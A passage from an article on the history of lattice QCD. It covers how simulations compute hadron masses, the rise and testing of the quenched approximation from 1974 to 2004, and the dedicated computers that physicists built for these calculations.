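# Lattice QCD, 1974–2026: what limited a science whose experiments are computations

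## What lattice QCD computes and how computing power limits it

Lattice quantum chromodynamics, or lattice QCD, is a method for calculating the properties of protons, neutrons and related particles from the equations that govern their constituents. It replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points and uses a computer to evaluate the theory there. Kenneth Wilson, a physicist at Cornell University, proposed the grid formulation in 1974, and the first numerical simulations followed in 1979. Physicists now use it to compute particle masses and decay rates, the masses of quarks, the strength of the strong nuclear force and the behaviour of matter at the temperatures of the early universe. Because its experiments are computer runs, its history is an unusually long record of how a science develops when computing power is its main input.

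### Why pencil and paper fail

Protons and neutrons consist of quarks held together by particles called gluons, which carry the strong force much as photons carry the electromagnetic force. The theory of the strong force is quantum chromodynamics (QCD), named after the Greek for colour because physicists call the charge involved "colour". This charge comes in three kinds and is unrelated to visible colour. Gluons carry colour themselves, so they attract and scatter each other as well as quarks, whereas photons have no electric charge and do not act on one another directly. DeTar and Gottlieb (2004), in *Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics Comes of Age*, trace the difficulty of QCD to this one difference.

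Because gluons interact with each other, the force between quarks weakens as they approach and grows as they separate. Physicists express its strength as a pure number, the strong coupling. According to CERN Courier's *How strong is the strong interaction?* (2026), the coupling is about 0.118 in collisions at an energy of 91 GeV and grows to order one below about 1 GeV. (A GeV is a unit of energy and, in particle physics, of mass; a proton weighs 0.94 GeV.) Perturbation theory, the standard pencil-and-paper technique, expresses an answer as a series in powers of the coupling. When the coupling is 0.118, the first three powers are 0.118, 0.014 and 0.0016, so a few terms usually suffice. When it is near one, the later terms are as large as the early ones, and cutting the series off anywhere gives a meaningless answer.

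The series fails at the low energies at which protons exist. Pulling a quark out of a proton takes so much energy that, before the quark has moved much farther than the proton's radius of about one femtometre (fm, 10⁻¹⁵ m), a new quark and antiquark form. These pair off with the old ones, so no quark ever emerges alone. Quarks therefore appear only inside composite particles, the hadrons: mesons, made of a quark and an antiquark, and baryons such as the proton, made of three quarks. The quarks in a proton weigh only a few thousandths of a GeV each and gluons weigh nothing, so most of the proton's mass has to come from the energy of the fields inside it, as Quanta Magazine's *What Goes On in a Proton?* (2020) explains for lay readers. Briceño's *Introduction to Lattice Field Theory* (2025) notes that, more than fifty years after settling on QCD, physicists still have no analytic method for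 calculating hadron masses that can be made more accurate step by step.

### A weighted average over gluon fields

Wilson's grid has three dimensions of space and one of time, and the distance between neighbouring points is the lattice spacing, *a*. Quark fields sit on the points, and gluon fields sit on the links between neighbouring points. Each link carries a 3 × 3 matrix U of complex numbers that relates colour at one end to colour at the other. A complete set of link matrices for the grid is called a configuration. Every configuration has an action, S[U], which is a single number. In the simplest version, it comes from multiplying the four matrices around each smallest square of the grid and summing over all the squares.

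In quantum theory the vacuum has no single gluon field. A measurable quantity is an average over all possible fields, which physicists call a path integral. Two steps on paper make the average fit for a computer. Treating time as an imaginary number turns weights that oscillate into weights that decay exponentially, and the problem then has the form of a problem in statistical mechanics. The quark fields also drop out, because one can do that part of the integral exactly, and they leave behind the determinant of a large matrix M[U] that describes how quarks move through the gluon field U. For any quantity O the result is

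⟨O⟩ = ∫ dU O[U] det M[U] exp(−S[U]) ÷ ∫ dU det M[U] exp(−S[U]).

The factor exp(−S[U]) gives more weight to gluon fields with a low action. The determinant accounts for the effect of sea quarks, the quark–antiquark pairs that constantly appear and vanish in the vacuum. Setting the determinant to one gives the quenched approximation, which takes far less computing power. Researchers relied on it for many years.

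The integral has too many variables to evaluate directly. DeTar and Gottlieb describe one of the larger grids of 2004, with 28 points in each direction of space and 96 in time. Each of its about 2.1 million points has four links, and each link needs eight numbers, so there are 67 million integration variables. Trying only two values of each variable would mean evaluating the integrand 2 to the power of 67 million times. Physicists instead generate a random sample of configurations, each with a probability proportional to its weight det M[U] exp(−S[U]), and take a plain average of O over the sample. This works only where the weight is never negative, since otherwise it cannot serve as a probability.

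The simplest method for such sampling is the Metropolis algorithm. DeGrand's 1996 lectures, *Lattice Gauge Theory for QCD*, describe it for a theory without sea quarks. The algorithm proposes a reversible change to the current configuration, which has action S, and computes the new action S′. If S′ is lower than S, it accepts the change. If S′ is higher, it accepts the change with probability exp(−(S′ − S)). After enough repetitions, the starting point no longer matters, and the chain visits configurations in proportion to their weights. Sea quarks make this much harder, because changing any one link alters the determinant for the whole grid. Programs that include them therefore update all the links together, usually with Hybrid Monte Carlo, an algorithm from 1987.

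Configurations play the part that recorded collisions play at an accelerator. They take a lot of computing power to make, but a group can use them for many purposes. Aarts, Bali and colleagues (2026) report in *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* that different groups reuse the same sets for more than a decade.

### From a configuration to a mass

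To extract a particle's mass, physicists first calculate how quarks travel through each configuration by solving a system of linear equations, M x = b. The vector b is zero everywhere except at one grid point, where it represents a quark with one colour and one spin component. The solution x gives the resulting quark field across the grid. With three colours and four spin components, there are twelve such systems for each starting point, and their solutions together form the quark's propagator.

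M is very large, but most of its entries are zero because each point couples directly only to its neighbours. Solvers exploit this by starting from a guess and improving it, repeatedly applying M to a trial vector. Today's grids have between 10⁷ and 10⁹ points, and one system has around 10¹⁰ unknowns. Aarts and colleagues report that solving these systems repeatedly uses more computing time than anything else. Physicists must solve them both to generate configurations with sea quarks and to measure anything on those configurations.

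Multiplying propagators together in the right pattern gives a correlator, C(t): the average product of an operator that creates, say, a proton at time zero and one that removes it at time t. The creating operator produces every state with the proton's quantum numbers, the heavier ones included, so the correlator is a sum of exponentials,

C(t) = A₀ exp(−E₀t) + A₁ exp(−E₁t) + …

Heavier states have larger energies, so their contributions decay faster. At late times only the lightest state remains, and for a particle at rest its energy is its mass m, so C(t) falls as exp(−mt). The logarithm of the ratio C(t)/C(t + a) then settles to a constant, which is the mass in units of the inverse lattice spacing. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1 fm, a proton's correlator shrinks at late times to roughly 62 per cent of its value with each step. For most particles, however, the signal is lost in statistical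 noise at the same late times when the heavier states have died away.

The computation gives a pure number, the product *am* of the lattice spacing and a particle's mass. Converting it to a mass requires a measurement, commonly the mass of the Ω baryon, a particle made of three strange quarks. Dividing the computed *am*_Ω by the measured mass gives the lattice spacing. Physicists therefore can't set the spacing directly. To get a finer grid, they change the coupling in the program and find out afterwards how fine the grid has become. They also use measurements to fix the quark masses. They adjust the light quark mass until the computed pion mass matches the measured one, then do the same for the strange quark with the kaon and for the charm quark with a charmed meson. The only measured inputs are one number for each quark mass and one for the spacing, so every other mass and decay rate is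 a prediction.

### Two kinds of error and three limits

Averages over a random sample have a statistical error that falls as 1/√N for N independent configurations, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many. In practice, N is smaller than the number of stored configurations, because each is made by modifying the previous one and therefore resembles it.

A systematic error is one that more samples do not reduce. The most important ones in lattice QCD arise because a computer can hold only a finite number of grid points, and because light quarks are expensive. Briceño puts the remedy in one formula,

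m(physical) = lim a→0 · lim V→∞ · lim m_q→m_q(physical) of m(a, V, m_q),

where V is the volume of the box and m_q stands for the quark masses. No single run satisfies it. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (2026) describes the usual practice, which is to analyse several sets of configurations that differ in spacing, box size and quark mass and to extrapolate from them.

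The continuum limit removes the grid by taking its spacing, *a*, to zero. Present spacings range from about 0.1 fm down to 0.04 fm, and the error they leave typically shrinks in proportion to *a* or, in better formulations, *a*². QCD can be written on a grid in many ways, which give different results at any finite spacing but must agree in the limit, so independent groups can use different formulations to check each other's results.

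The box must be large enough to hold a hadron. DeGrand shows that the computed mass of the rho meson hardly changes as the box shrinks to about 2 fm across, then rises as the box begins to squeeze the particle. In *Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics*, a review for the Particle Data Group, Davies, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) set the minimum at 2–3 fm. For many quantities, the important factor is the size of the box relative to the range of the force between hadrons, which grows as the pion gets lighter. Simulating lighter quarks therefore also requires a larger box.

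As the mass of the light quarks in a simulation falls towards its natural value, M comes close to having no inverse, so solvers need more iterations. For decades, most groups therefore simulated quarks that were too heavy and extrapolated to the physical point, where the pion has its true mass of about 135–140 MeV (0.135–0.140 GeV).

DeGrand gave a rough rule for how the cost of a run grew, as matters stood in 1996:

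cost ∝ (L/a)⁴ × (1/a)^(1 to 2) × (1/m_q)^(2 to 3).

L is the length of the box, and the first factor counts grid points. The second arises because successive configurations resemble each other more on finer grids, so the chain has to run longer. The third comes from the harder linear systems and further slowing of the chain. By this rule, halving the spacing in a box of fixed size multiplied the computation required by 32 to 64, and halving the quark mass multiplied it by 4 to 8. A shortage of computing power therefore appears as an error bar on a lattice result, and a group with a fixed allocation of computing time has to choose which error to reduce.

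### What one number cost in 2003

Gellrich, Pop and colleagues (2003), in *Lattice QCD Calculations on Commodity Clusters at DESY*, worked through an example from the German particle physics laboratory DESY. They took a grid of 32³ × 64 points, about 2.1 million in all, which was realistic at the time for a calculation without sea quarks. Applying M to a vector once on this grid takes 2.8 billion arithmetic operations (2.8 Gflop), or some 1,300 per grid point. Each solve needs about 200 such applications, each configuration needs 12 solves, and a respectable statistical error needs about 1,000 configurations:

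12 × 200 × 1,000 × 2.8 Gflop ≈ 6.6 Pflop, or 6.6 × 10¹⁵ operations.

A standard PC of the day might have sustained 500 million operations a second on this problem, and would have needed about five months to produce one physical result at one spacing, one box size and one set of quark masses, without sea quarks. This estimate excludes the work of generating the configurations. Taking each of the three limits required further runs. Including sea quarks multiplied the computation by at least 100, which raised the time for a single result to about 40 years.

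By the same arithmetic, a machine sustaining a trillion operations a second would take under two hours for the first calculation and about eight days for the second. A group with such a machine can take on calculations that nobody would start on a PC, repeat them at several spacings and correct them when they go wrong. Gellrich and colleagues stressed that the field needed several teraflops "in one piece", meaning many processors working on the same problem at once, because a large collection of unconnected PCs could not do the job.

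### Three meanings of "compute-bound"

People use "compute-bound" in different senses. In one sense, a field is compute-bound if its experiments are themselves computations, as they are in lattice QCD. Physicists use measured values to fix the quark masses and the lattice spacing, and again to compare a prediction with nature. Between those steps the computer is the only apparatus, and getting new data requires a new run.

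Computer engineers use "compute-bound" more narrowly, for a program whose speed is limited by how fast the processor does arithmetic. They call a program memory-bound if the limit is how fast data arrives from memory. Lattice QCD is mostly not compute-bound in this sense. Applying M involves little arithmetic for each number fetched, and Aarts and colleagues find that memory bandwidth and communication between processors often set the limit, so a machine with twice the peak arithmetic speed may run a lattice program hardly any faster.

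The word can also express the claim that more computing, on its own, brings more results. This does not follow from the experiments being computations, because such a field could still stall for lack of a better algorithm or because of a systematic error that nobody had noticed. Gellrich and colleagues had just shown how badly they needed faster machines, but they also wrote that relying on them alone "would be too risky and not enough". Davies and colleagues name both the supply of computing and the efficiency of algorithms as limits on practical calculations.

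*The strength of the interaction between quarks and gluons* (Dalla Brida, Höllwieser and colleagues, 2025) determines the strong coupling by connecting the low energies of hadrons with the high energies at which perturbation theory is accurate. A single grid large enough to hold a hadron and fine enough for the high energies would have needed far more than 100 million points, and orders of magnitude more computing than anyone has. The team instead simulated many boxes of different sizes, relating each to one twice as large, and so followed the coupling step by step from about 0.2 GeV to 140 GeV. This approach, which rests on an idea from 1991, made possible a result of 0.1187 with an uncertainty of half a per cent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is statistical, and more computer time would reduce that part without any new idea. The record since 1974 is long enough to test whether more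 computing alone was sufficient to move the field forward.

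## First simulations and the quenched approximation, 1974–2004

When QCD became the leading candidate for a theory of the strong force in 1973, Kenneth Wilson lacked the mathematical skills that such theories normally required. Thirty years later, in *The Origins of Lattice Gauge Theory*, he recalled wanting to start original work at once rather than spend weeks or months absorbing other people's. He did know from statistical mechanics how to calculate with variables on a grid, and by the summer of 1973 he had rewritten QCD in that form. Jan Smit, a graduate student in Los Angeles, and the Russian physicist Alexander Polyakov each worked out a lattice version independently around the same time. The main result of Wilson's 1974 paper concerned confinement, the property that quarks never appear alone, although he wrote that it was "nowhere in my thinking" when he began.

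### Confinement on a coarse grid

Wilson considered a quark and an antiquark held a distance R apart for a time T. On the grid, their paths form two sides of a rectangle. The average product of the link matrices around the rectangle falls as exp(−E(R)T), where E(R) is the energy of the pair. If the coupling g in the action is large, one can expand this average in powers of 1/g², whereas perturbation theory uses powers of g. The leading term comes from tiling the rectangle with the smallest squares of the grid. Each square contributes a factor of 1/(3g²), and the rectangle contains RT/a² squares, so

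average ∝ (1/3g²)^(RT/a²), which means E(R) = σR, with σ = ln(3g²)/a².

The energy grows in proportion to the distance, so no finite amount of energy can pull the pair apart. The constant σ is the string tension, the force with which the quarks attract each other at long range. Creutz's *The Early Days of Lattice Gauge Theory* compares this force to a weight of about 14 tons.

This calculation leaves out sea quarks, and it holds only on a coarse grid. Ukawa (2015), in *Kenneth Wilson and lattice QCD*, estimates that matching σ to its measured value gives a spacing of about 0.5 fm, more than half the radius of a proton. A finer grid requires a smaller g, and the expansion eventually fails. As g decreases, the theory might change abruptly into a form without confinement, much as ice melts. Wilson's argument also predicts confinement for electromagnetism on a coarse grid, yet electrons are not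 confined. To settle the matter, physicists had to calculate at intermediate couplings, where neither the strong-coupling nor the weak-coupling expansion works, but they had no practical way to do so. Ukawa notes that the idea was slow to catch on.

### The first simulations, 1979–1980

In 1979 Michael Creutz, Laurence Jacobs and Claudio Rebbi, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, ran the first numerical simulations on a Control Data 7600 computer. They began with a toy version of the theory in which each link holds only the number +1 or −1. The program visits the links in turn. At each one it calculates the action S for both values, and it then picks +1 at random with probability

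exp(−βS(+1)) ÷ [exp(−βS(+1)) + exp(−βS(−1))],

where β is proportional to 1/g².

An advantage of the toy theory was that some of its properties were known exactly. In *Experiments with a Gauge Invariant Ising System* (1979), the three physicists, who put the word "data" in quotation marks, reported an abrupt transition between two phases. Their results contradicted one approximate pen-and-paper method but agreed with an exact relation between the two phases and with a separate expansion.

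Creutz then simulated a theory with 2 × 2 link matrices, which is closer to QCD but still simpler than it, and measured the string tension at a range of couplings. If confinement survives in the continuum, the tension in grid units must shrink at a definite rate as g decreases. Creutz's values shrank at the predicted rate, which suggested that the confinement found on coarse grids extended to fine ones. Ukawa points out that a rigorous proof was still missing in 2015, but says the method immediately drew particle theorists into the subject.

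### The first hadron masses, 1981–1983

None of these simulations contained quarks. In 1981 Herbert Hamber and Giorgio Parisi, and separately Donald Weingarten, added them to compute hadron masses. Hamber and Parisi used a grid of 6³ × 12 points, 2,592 in all, with the 3 × 3 matrices of QCD. Weingarten used a larger grid of 12⁴ points but replaced these with a finite set of 2 × 2 matrices. Both calculated how quarks travel through configurations generated without sea quarks, and read the masses from the decay of correlators. Hamber and Parisi also found that a symmetry of nearly massless quarks breaks spontaneously, as it must for QCD to explain why pions are so light.

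The samples were tiny. In *50 Years of Quantum Chromodynamics* (2022), one physicist who started at about this time recalls a grid of 6² × 12 × 18 points and so few configurations that "we knew each one by name". Even so, reports of success came quickly. *Hadron spectroscopy in lattice QCD* (1982), by Fucito, Martinelli and colleagues, reported that its calculated masses agreed with the observed spectrum. *Monte Carlo yields hadron masses* (1982), in Physics Today, reported reactions from careful scrutiny of the premises to great enthusiasm.

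Hamber and Parisi were more guarded a year later in *Considerations on Numerical Analysis of QCD*, written with Enzo Marinari and Rebbi (Hamber, Marinari and colleagues, 1983). They warned that existing results suffered from systematic errors, for example from small grids, that were "very difficult to control". They expected larger grids to bring these errors under control, and they expected calculations with sea quarks to take about as much computer time as those without. The forecast about sea quarks was badly wrong. The DESY estimate of 2003 was that including them took at least 100 times as much computer time, and for two decades most lattice calculations continued to leave them out.

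### What quenching leaves out

The quenched approximation sets det M[U] to one for every configuration, so the weight of a configuration is exp(−S[U]) alone. Physicists still compute propagators for the quarks that make up a hadron. The gluons affect these quarks, but the approximation leaves out the quark–antiquark pairs that would form in the vacuum and alter the gluons.

Without the determinant, a program can calculate how changing a link affects the action from just the six smallest squares that contain the link, whatever the size of the grid. Including the determinant removes this shortcut. DeTar and Gottlieb estimate that it increases the computation by a few orders of magnitude as the two lightest quarks approach their natural masses.

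Physicists had reason to hope that the loss would be small. Sea quarks screen colour charge somewhat as the molecules of an insulator screen electric charge, by an amount that varies with distance. Quenching in effect replaces this varying screening with a constant, which physicists absorb when they adjust the coupling to reproduce a measured quantity, as they do anyway. Weingarten argued in 1982 that this might be fairly reliable for the lightest hadrons. But an adjustment that is right for one quantity is generally wrong for another that depends on the force at a different distance.

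Physicists also could not measure the quenching error from within a quenched calculation, because it offers no series of runs to extrapolate from, as there is for the spacing, the box size and the quark mass. Formally, the parameter to vary is n_f, the number of kinds of sea quark. For sea quarks of equal mass, the weight contains det M raised to the power n_f, and quenching sets n_f to zero. *Numerical Estimates for the Spectrum of Quantum Chromodynamics* (1983) discussed how to compute masses to lowest order in n_f. But going from zero to three means calculating the determinant, which quenching was meant to avoid. Physicists therefore call the error uncontrolled. More samples, finer grids and larger boxes make the results more accurate for the quenched theory, but they don't remove the difference between that theory and QCD.

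### The GF11 spectrum of 1993

A group at IBM that included Weingarten was the first to carry out all three extrapolations systematically, using a computer called GF11. Butler, Chen and colleagues reported the work in *Hadron Mass Predictions of the Valence Approximation to Lattice QCD* ("valence approximation" is another name for quenching). They took the continuum limit from grids of 16³ × 32, 24³ × 36 and 30 × 32² × 40 points, with spacings from about 0.14 to 0.07 fm and boxes all about 2.3 fm across. At the lightest quark masses, they used a little under 220 configurations on each grid. They used a further grid of 24³ × 32 points at the coarsest spacing to correct for the size of the box. The calculations took about a year.

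The lightest quarks in these runs had about 0.3 times the mass of the strange quark, because the programs ran too slowly at smaller masses. The group used straight-line fits to extrapolate to the physical mass of the light quarks. It obtained the masses of strange hadrons from the same fits, without simulating any particle that combined strange and light quarks.

Butler and colleagues calculated eight mass ratios, each of which differed from experiment by no more than 6 per cent and no more than 1.6 times its statistical error. The ratio of the proton's mass to the rho meson's, for example, was 1.219 ± 0.105, compared with a measured 1.222. They took the results as quantitative confirmation of both QCD's mass predictions and the quenched approximation. They thought it unlikely that quenched masses would match experiment in eight cases but differ significantly from those of full QCD.

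Butler, Chen and colleagues repeated this judgement in a longer account, *Hadron Masses from the Valence Approximation to Lattice QCD*. They also discussed a warning from theorists that quenched masses might behave abnormally when quarks become very light, but judged that the effect set in below the range of quark masses that mattered to them.

### The CP-PACS spectrum of 1999

A Japanese collaboration took GF11's agreement with experiment as a reason to test quenched QCD more precisely. Aoki, Boyd and colleagues reported progress from early runs on the collaboration's own computer, CP-PACS, in *CP-PACS Result for the Quenched Light Hadron Spectrum*. They described the "next, and final, step" for quenched QCD as making the calculation accurate enough to reveal any deviation from experiment.

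For the final spectrum, Aoki, Boyd and colleagues used four grids in *Quenched Light Hadron Spectrum*, from 32³ × 56 points at a spacing of 0.10 fm to 64³ × 112 points at 0.05 fm. The largest grid had 24 times as many points as GF11's largest. The boxes were a little over 3 fm across, and the quarks were lighter than in earlier work of this kind. The number of configurations ranged from 800 on the coarsest grid to 150 on the finest. The statistical errors fell to 1–3 per cent.

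Both groups used the rho meson to set the lattice spacing. The table gives the percentage difference between calculated and measured masses when the kaon is used to set the strange quark's mass.

| Particle | Butler and colleagues (GF11) | Aoki and colleagues (CP-PACS) |
|---|---|---|
| K* meson | +0.3 ± 1.4 | −4.2 ± 1.0 |
| φ meson | +0.5 ± 2.4 | −6.1 ± 1.3 |
| Proton | −0.2 ± 8.6 | −6.6 ± 2.7 |
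| Δ baryon | −0.6 ± 6.9 | +2.0 ± 2.8 |
| Σ* baryon | +1.0 ± 4.2 | −1.8 ± 2.1 |
| Ξ* baryon | +3.4 ± 3.4 | −4.7 ± 1.7 |
| Ω baryon | +5.6 ± 4.5 | −6.7 ± 1.4 |

The most statistically significant discrepancy was in the mass of the Ξ baryon, which was 8.7 per cent, or 6.8 standard errors, too light. Fixing the strange quark's mass with the φ meson instead of the kaon corrected the masses of the K* and most of the baryons, but made the kaon 11 per cent too heavy. No value of the strange quark's mass reproduced all the measured hadron masses. *Strangeness in Lattice QCD*, a review from 2000, called this the first significant deviation between the quenched spectrum and nature.

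Aoki and colleagues also found strong evidence of the abnormal behaviour that theorists had predicted for small quark masses. In quenched QCD, the squared pion mass contains an extra logarithm of the quark mass, which becomes more important as the quarks get lighter. In this respect, a quenched calculation becomes less like QCD as its quark masses approach their physical values.

### Why agreement had been weak evidence

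The proton shows most clearly how the error had stayed hidden. CP-PACS found a quenched proton mass 6.6 per cent below the measured value. GF11's result was within 0.2 per cent of the measured mass, but its uncertainty was 8.6 per cent, so it was compatible with both values. If the errors follow a bell curve, GF11's result was only about 1.3 times as likely with no quenching effect as with a 6.6 per cent reduction in mass, so the close match provided almost no evidence about whether quenching caused an error of that size. Reducing the uncertainty from 8.6 to 2.7 per cent by sampling alone would have taken about ten times as many independent configurations.

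GF11's successes were weaker evidence than they seemed, because its eight ratios were far from being independent tests. All eight had the same rho mass in the denominator, and the results for the strange particles came from the same straight-line fits as the others.

Large error bars do not explain everything, though. For the K*, the φ and the Ω, the two calculations differ by about two and a half times their combined errors, although both were of the same quenched quantities. GF11 had extrapolated from coarser grids and heavier quarks, and chance may also have contributed. For the two mesons, this put GF11's results almost exactly on the measured values, so nobody had reason to look for a mistake.

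The proton mass was one of the weaker discrepancies in the CP-PACS results, at 2.5 standard errors. A separate quenched calculation by the American MILC collaboration, using a different formulation of quarks, had found a proton 3 per cent too heavy, with an error of 4 per cent. Reviewers at the time asked for further corroboration. The evidence against quenching was the pattern of discrepancies across many particles and the failure to find one strange quark mass that fit them all. This evidence did not show directly that the discrepancies came from omitting sea quarks, which required running the same calculation with and without them.

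### Nine quantities with and without sea quarks

Several British and American groups published such a comparison in *High-Precision Lattice QCD Confronts Experiment* (Davies, Follana and colleagues, 2003). They used a new version of staggered quarks, a formulation that stores fewer numbers at each grid point, and reported that it was 50 to 1,000 times more efficient than alternatives of comparable accuracy. This let them include all three light kinds of sea quark, on grids with spacings of about 1/8 and 1/11 fm and a box 2.5 fm across. Their lightest quarks were still three times too heavy, but extrapolating to the real masses changed the pion and kaon results by only 4 to 9 per cent.

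They fixed the theory's five parameters, four quark masses and the coupling, with five measurements. They then calculated nine other quantities that experiments had measured to better than 1 per cent. These were the decay constants of the pion and kaon, which govern how fast they decay, and seven mass differences, most of them between states made of heavy quarks. Without sea quarks, the results missed experiment by as much as 10 to 15 per cent, and by 20 to 30 per cent if they tuned the parameters to other measurements. With sea quarks, all nine agreed with experiment to within errors of 3 per cent or less.

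The same paper also showed that the quenched theory was inconsistent by determining the strong coupling twice, each time using a different mass difference between heavy mesons to set the lattice spacing. Quenched QCD gave 0.177 and 0.168, which are ten standard deviations apart and both about 25 per cent below the physical value. A theory with the wrong screening can reproduce either mass difference but not both. The two values moved closer together as the sea quarks became lighter, and with realistic sea quarks both methods gave 0.234 on the same grid.

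The quenched results in this comparison came from the 1/8 fm grid alone, with an approximate correction for the lattice spacing taken from the runs that included sea quarks. The comparison also covered only "gold-plated" quantities, those that existing methods could handle reliably. That excluded unstable particles such as the rho, and the groups wrote that calculations for the proton and related particles were not yet under control. The treatment of the sea quarks was also open to theoretical doubt. Staggered quarks come in four copies, so the groups took the fourth root of the determinant to count each sea quark once. Hamber and colleagues had proposed this way of dividing out the surplus copies in 1983, but Wingate's *Status of Lattice Flavor Physics* still described it in 2004 as lacking theoretical justification.

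All nine answers were also known in advance, so the groups set out to predict the decay rates of mesons containing a charm quark before an experiment at Cornell measured them. *Status of heavy quark physics from the lattice*, a 2006 review, reports that the groups calculated charmed-meson decay constants and the mass of the B_c meson while these were still unknown or poorly known. Precise measurements followed, and they again showed that sea quarks were very important for agreement between calculation and experiment.

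### The case for quenching

Defenders of quenching could argue that physicists had had few alternatives. Before the new formulation, most calculations that included sea quarks had only the two lightest kinds, with masses 10 to 20 times too large. Quenched calculations could at least use fine lattice spacings and large boxes, so physicists could study the errors from spacing and box size separately and learn to remove them.

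Much of what physicists learned from quenched simulations carried over to the full theory, as defenders of the approximation had said it would. Butler and colleagues had listed developing techniques for the full theory among their aims. Their improved solvers ran up to six times faster, and would have cut their year of computing to under four months. The step-by-step method that later gave the strong coupling to half a per cent was first tested in the 1990s in a theory of gluons alone. The ALPHA collaboration followed the coupling in that theory from a few hundred MeV to 10 GeV, and physicists later repeated the work with two, three and four kinds of sea quark.

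The claim that the quenched approximation was right to about 10 per cent is weaker. *Lattice Gauge Theory*, a 1999 review, concluded from the CP-PACS masses that the approximation "works surprisingly well", which is fair for the masses of light hadrons but less so for other quantities. In the same CP-PACS runs the kaon's decay constant came out 13 per cent too small, and the 2003 comparison found errors of up to 30 per cent, depending on the tuning. Physicists also got the 10 per cent figure by comparing results with measurements, so it could not serve as an error bar for quantities that nobody had measured, which were the main reason for doing the calculations.

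The mass of the strange quark is an example. Confinement prevents physicists from measuring a quark's mass directly, so they calculate it from the masses of hadrons. Aoki and colleagues obtained 115 MeV using the kaon mass as input and 143 MeV using the φ meson mass. The statistical errors were 2 and 4 per cent, too small to explain the difference, and a group that used only one input would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

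## Computers for lattice QCD, from home-built machines to GPUs, 1982–2026

Physicists stayed with the quenched approximation for so long largely because no computer they could afford was fast enough for the full theory. In 1993 the best machines dedicated to lattice QCD sustained about 5 billion arithmetic operations a second. Mawhinney, in *The 1 Teraflops QCDSP computer*, estimated that going beyond quenching would take about a trillion a second. A commercial machine of that speed would have cost about $100 million. Mawhinney's group at Columbia University in New York thought it could build one from $3 million in parts, and by 1998 it had completed two machines with a combined peak speed of a trillion operations a second.

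Engineers measure such speeds in flops, or floating-point operations per second. A megaflop is a million of these, a gigaflop a billion, a teraflop a trillion and a petaflop a thousand trillion. A machine's peak speed is its speed when every arithmetic unit is always busy. Its sustained speed is the speed it reaches when running a real program, so cost per sustained megaflop is a better guide to value than cost per peak megaflop.

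### Why a grid suits parallel machines

A parallel computer divides one problem among many processors, and lattice QCD divides unusually well. *Performance of machines for lattice QCD simulations* (2005) gives the example of a grid of 32³ × 64 points spread over 8,192 processors, each holding a block of 4⁴ points. Every processor runs the same program on a block of the same shape. Because the quark matrix M couples each point only to its neighbours, a processor exchanges data only with those holding adjacent blocks, in a pattern that never changes. The main exceptions are sums over the whole grid, which solvers need at every iteration.

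Communication between processors still sets a limit. A block with ℓ points along each side contains ℓ⁴ points and needs data from 8ℓ³ points outside it, or 8/ℓ outside points for each point inside. This ratio is 1/2 for ℓ = 16 and 2 for ℓ = 4. Spreading a fixed grid over more processors makes each block smaller, which increases the communication needed for each unit of arithmetic. It also makes the messages shorter, so latency, the delay before a message arrives, begins to matter more than the number of bytes a connection can carry per second.

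Groups can largely avoid this problem when they take measurements on stored configurations, because they can give different configurations to different machines. But each new configuration in a chain depends on the one before it, so generating them faster means using more processors on the same grid, which requires small blocks and fast connections.

Commercial supercomputers made little use of parallelism in 1980. In the talk *The co-evolution of HPC computing and LQCD* (2024), Christ, one of the designers of the Columbia machines, put the potential gain from combining parallelism with the new integrated circuits at a factor of 100. A network that joins only neighbouring processors is also cheap, because it needs no switches. Between 1980 and 1985, groups at Caltech, Columbia, Tsukuba, Edinburgh, Rome, Fermilab and IBM started building parallel computers for QCD.

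### The machines physicists built

Columbia's first device, finished in 1983, consisted of three small circuit boards that multiplied link matrices for a PDP-11 minicomputer. It ran at 1 megaflop and made the minicomputer 20 times faster. A 16-processor machine followed in 1985. It cost $150,000 and took 65 microseconds to update a link of the grid, compared with 80 for a Cray-1 supercomputer and 15 for a newer Cray. By 1989 the group had a 256-processor version that sustained 6.7 gigaflops.

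At IBM, Beetem, Denneau and Weingarten worked on GF11, the computer that calculated the quenched spectrum of 1993. Lippert's *Recent development and perspectives of machines for lattice QCD* dates the project's start to 1983 and the first of the Italian APE machines to 1984. Nicola Cabibbo and Giorgio Parisi helped build APE at the Rome branch of INFN, Italy's national institute for nuclear physics. APE100 followed in 1993 and APEmille in 2001.

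The Japanese project behind CP-PACS worked with a manufacturer from the start. Iwasaki's *Status of the CP-PACS Project* describes a team of 33 physicists and computer scientists that began work in 1992 and chose Hitachi as its partner through formal bidding. The computer started up in March 1996, and an upgrade then doubled its peak speed to 600 gigaflops. Christ's 1999 survey, *Computers for Lattice QCD*, reports that it cost $22 million and ran QCD programs at more than half its peak speed.

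The Columbia group built QCDSP, the machine Mawhinney describes, from slow, cheap processors of a kind found in modems and mobile phones. Each cost $38 in 1997 and ran at 50 megaflops. Because each used only about one watt, thousands could be packed close together. A custom chip beside each processor fetched data from memory in advance and exchanged messages with eight neighbours over a network with four dimensions, like the grid. The larger of the two machines, at Brookhaven, had 12,288 processors and cost $1.85 million.

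CP-PACS cost about seven times as much as QCDSP per sustained megaflop, but it was more versatile. It worked in 64-bit double precision (about 16 decimal digits), while QCDSP's processors worked in 32-bit single precision (about 7 digits). It also had compilers for standard languages that could use its special hardware, and it appeared useful for problems other than QCD. QCDSP's low cost per megaflop depended partly on programming skill. *Status of the QCDSP project* gave a cost of $13.6 per delivered megaflop in 1998, when the best routine reached about 25 per cent of peak. A year later the fastest code reached 30 per cent, and Christ put the cost at $10.

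QCDOC, short for "QCD on a chip", combined a processor, 4 megabytes of memory and the network hardware on one custom chip. Boyle, Chen and colleagues (2004) designed the chip and IBM manufactured it. The network had six dimensions, which let users divide the machine into smaller ones using only software. In a test on a grid of 16⁴ points, speed was still rising in proportion to the number of processors at 1,024, when each processor held only 64 points. *Status of the QCDOC project* had projected in 2001 that the first machines would be ready in 2002, at $1 per sustained megaflop. They arrived about two years late and cost $1.1 per sustained megaflop.

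| Machine | Builders | Year | Sustained speed | Cost per sustained megaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-processor machine | Columbia | 1985 | 0.256 gigaflops (peak) | $590 (per peak megaflop) |
| 256-processor machine | Columbia | 1989 | 6.7 gigaflops | – |
| GF11 | IBM | begun 1983 | about 5 gigaflops | – |
| APE100 | INFN (Rome and Pisa) | 1993 | about 14 gigaflops per large unit | – |
| CP-PACS | Tsukuba, Hitachi | 1996 | 300 gigaflops | $73 |
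| QCDSP (Brookhaven) | Columbia | 1998 | 180 gigaflops | $10 |
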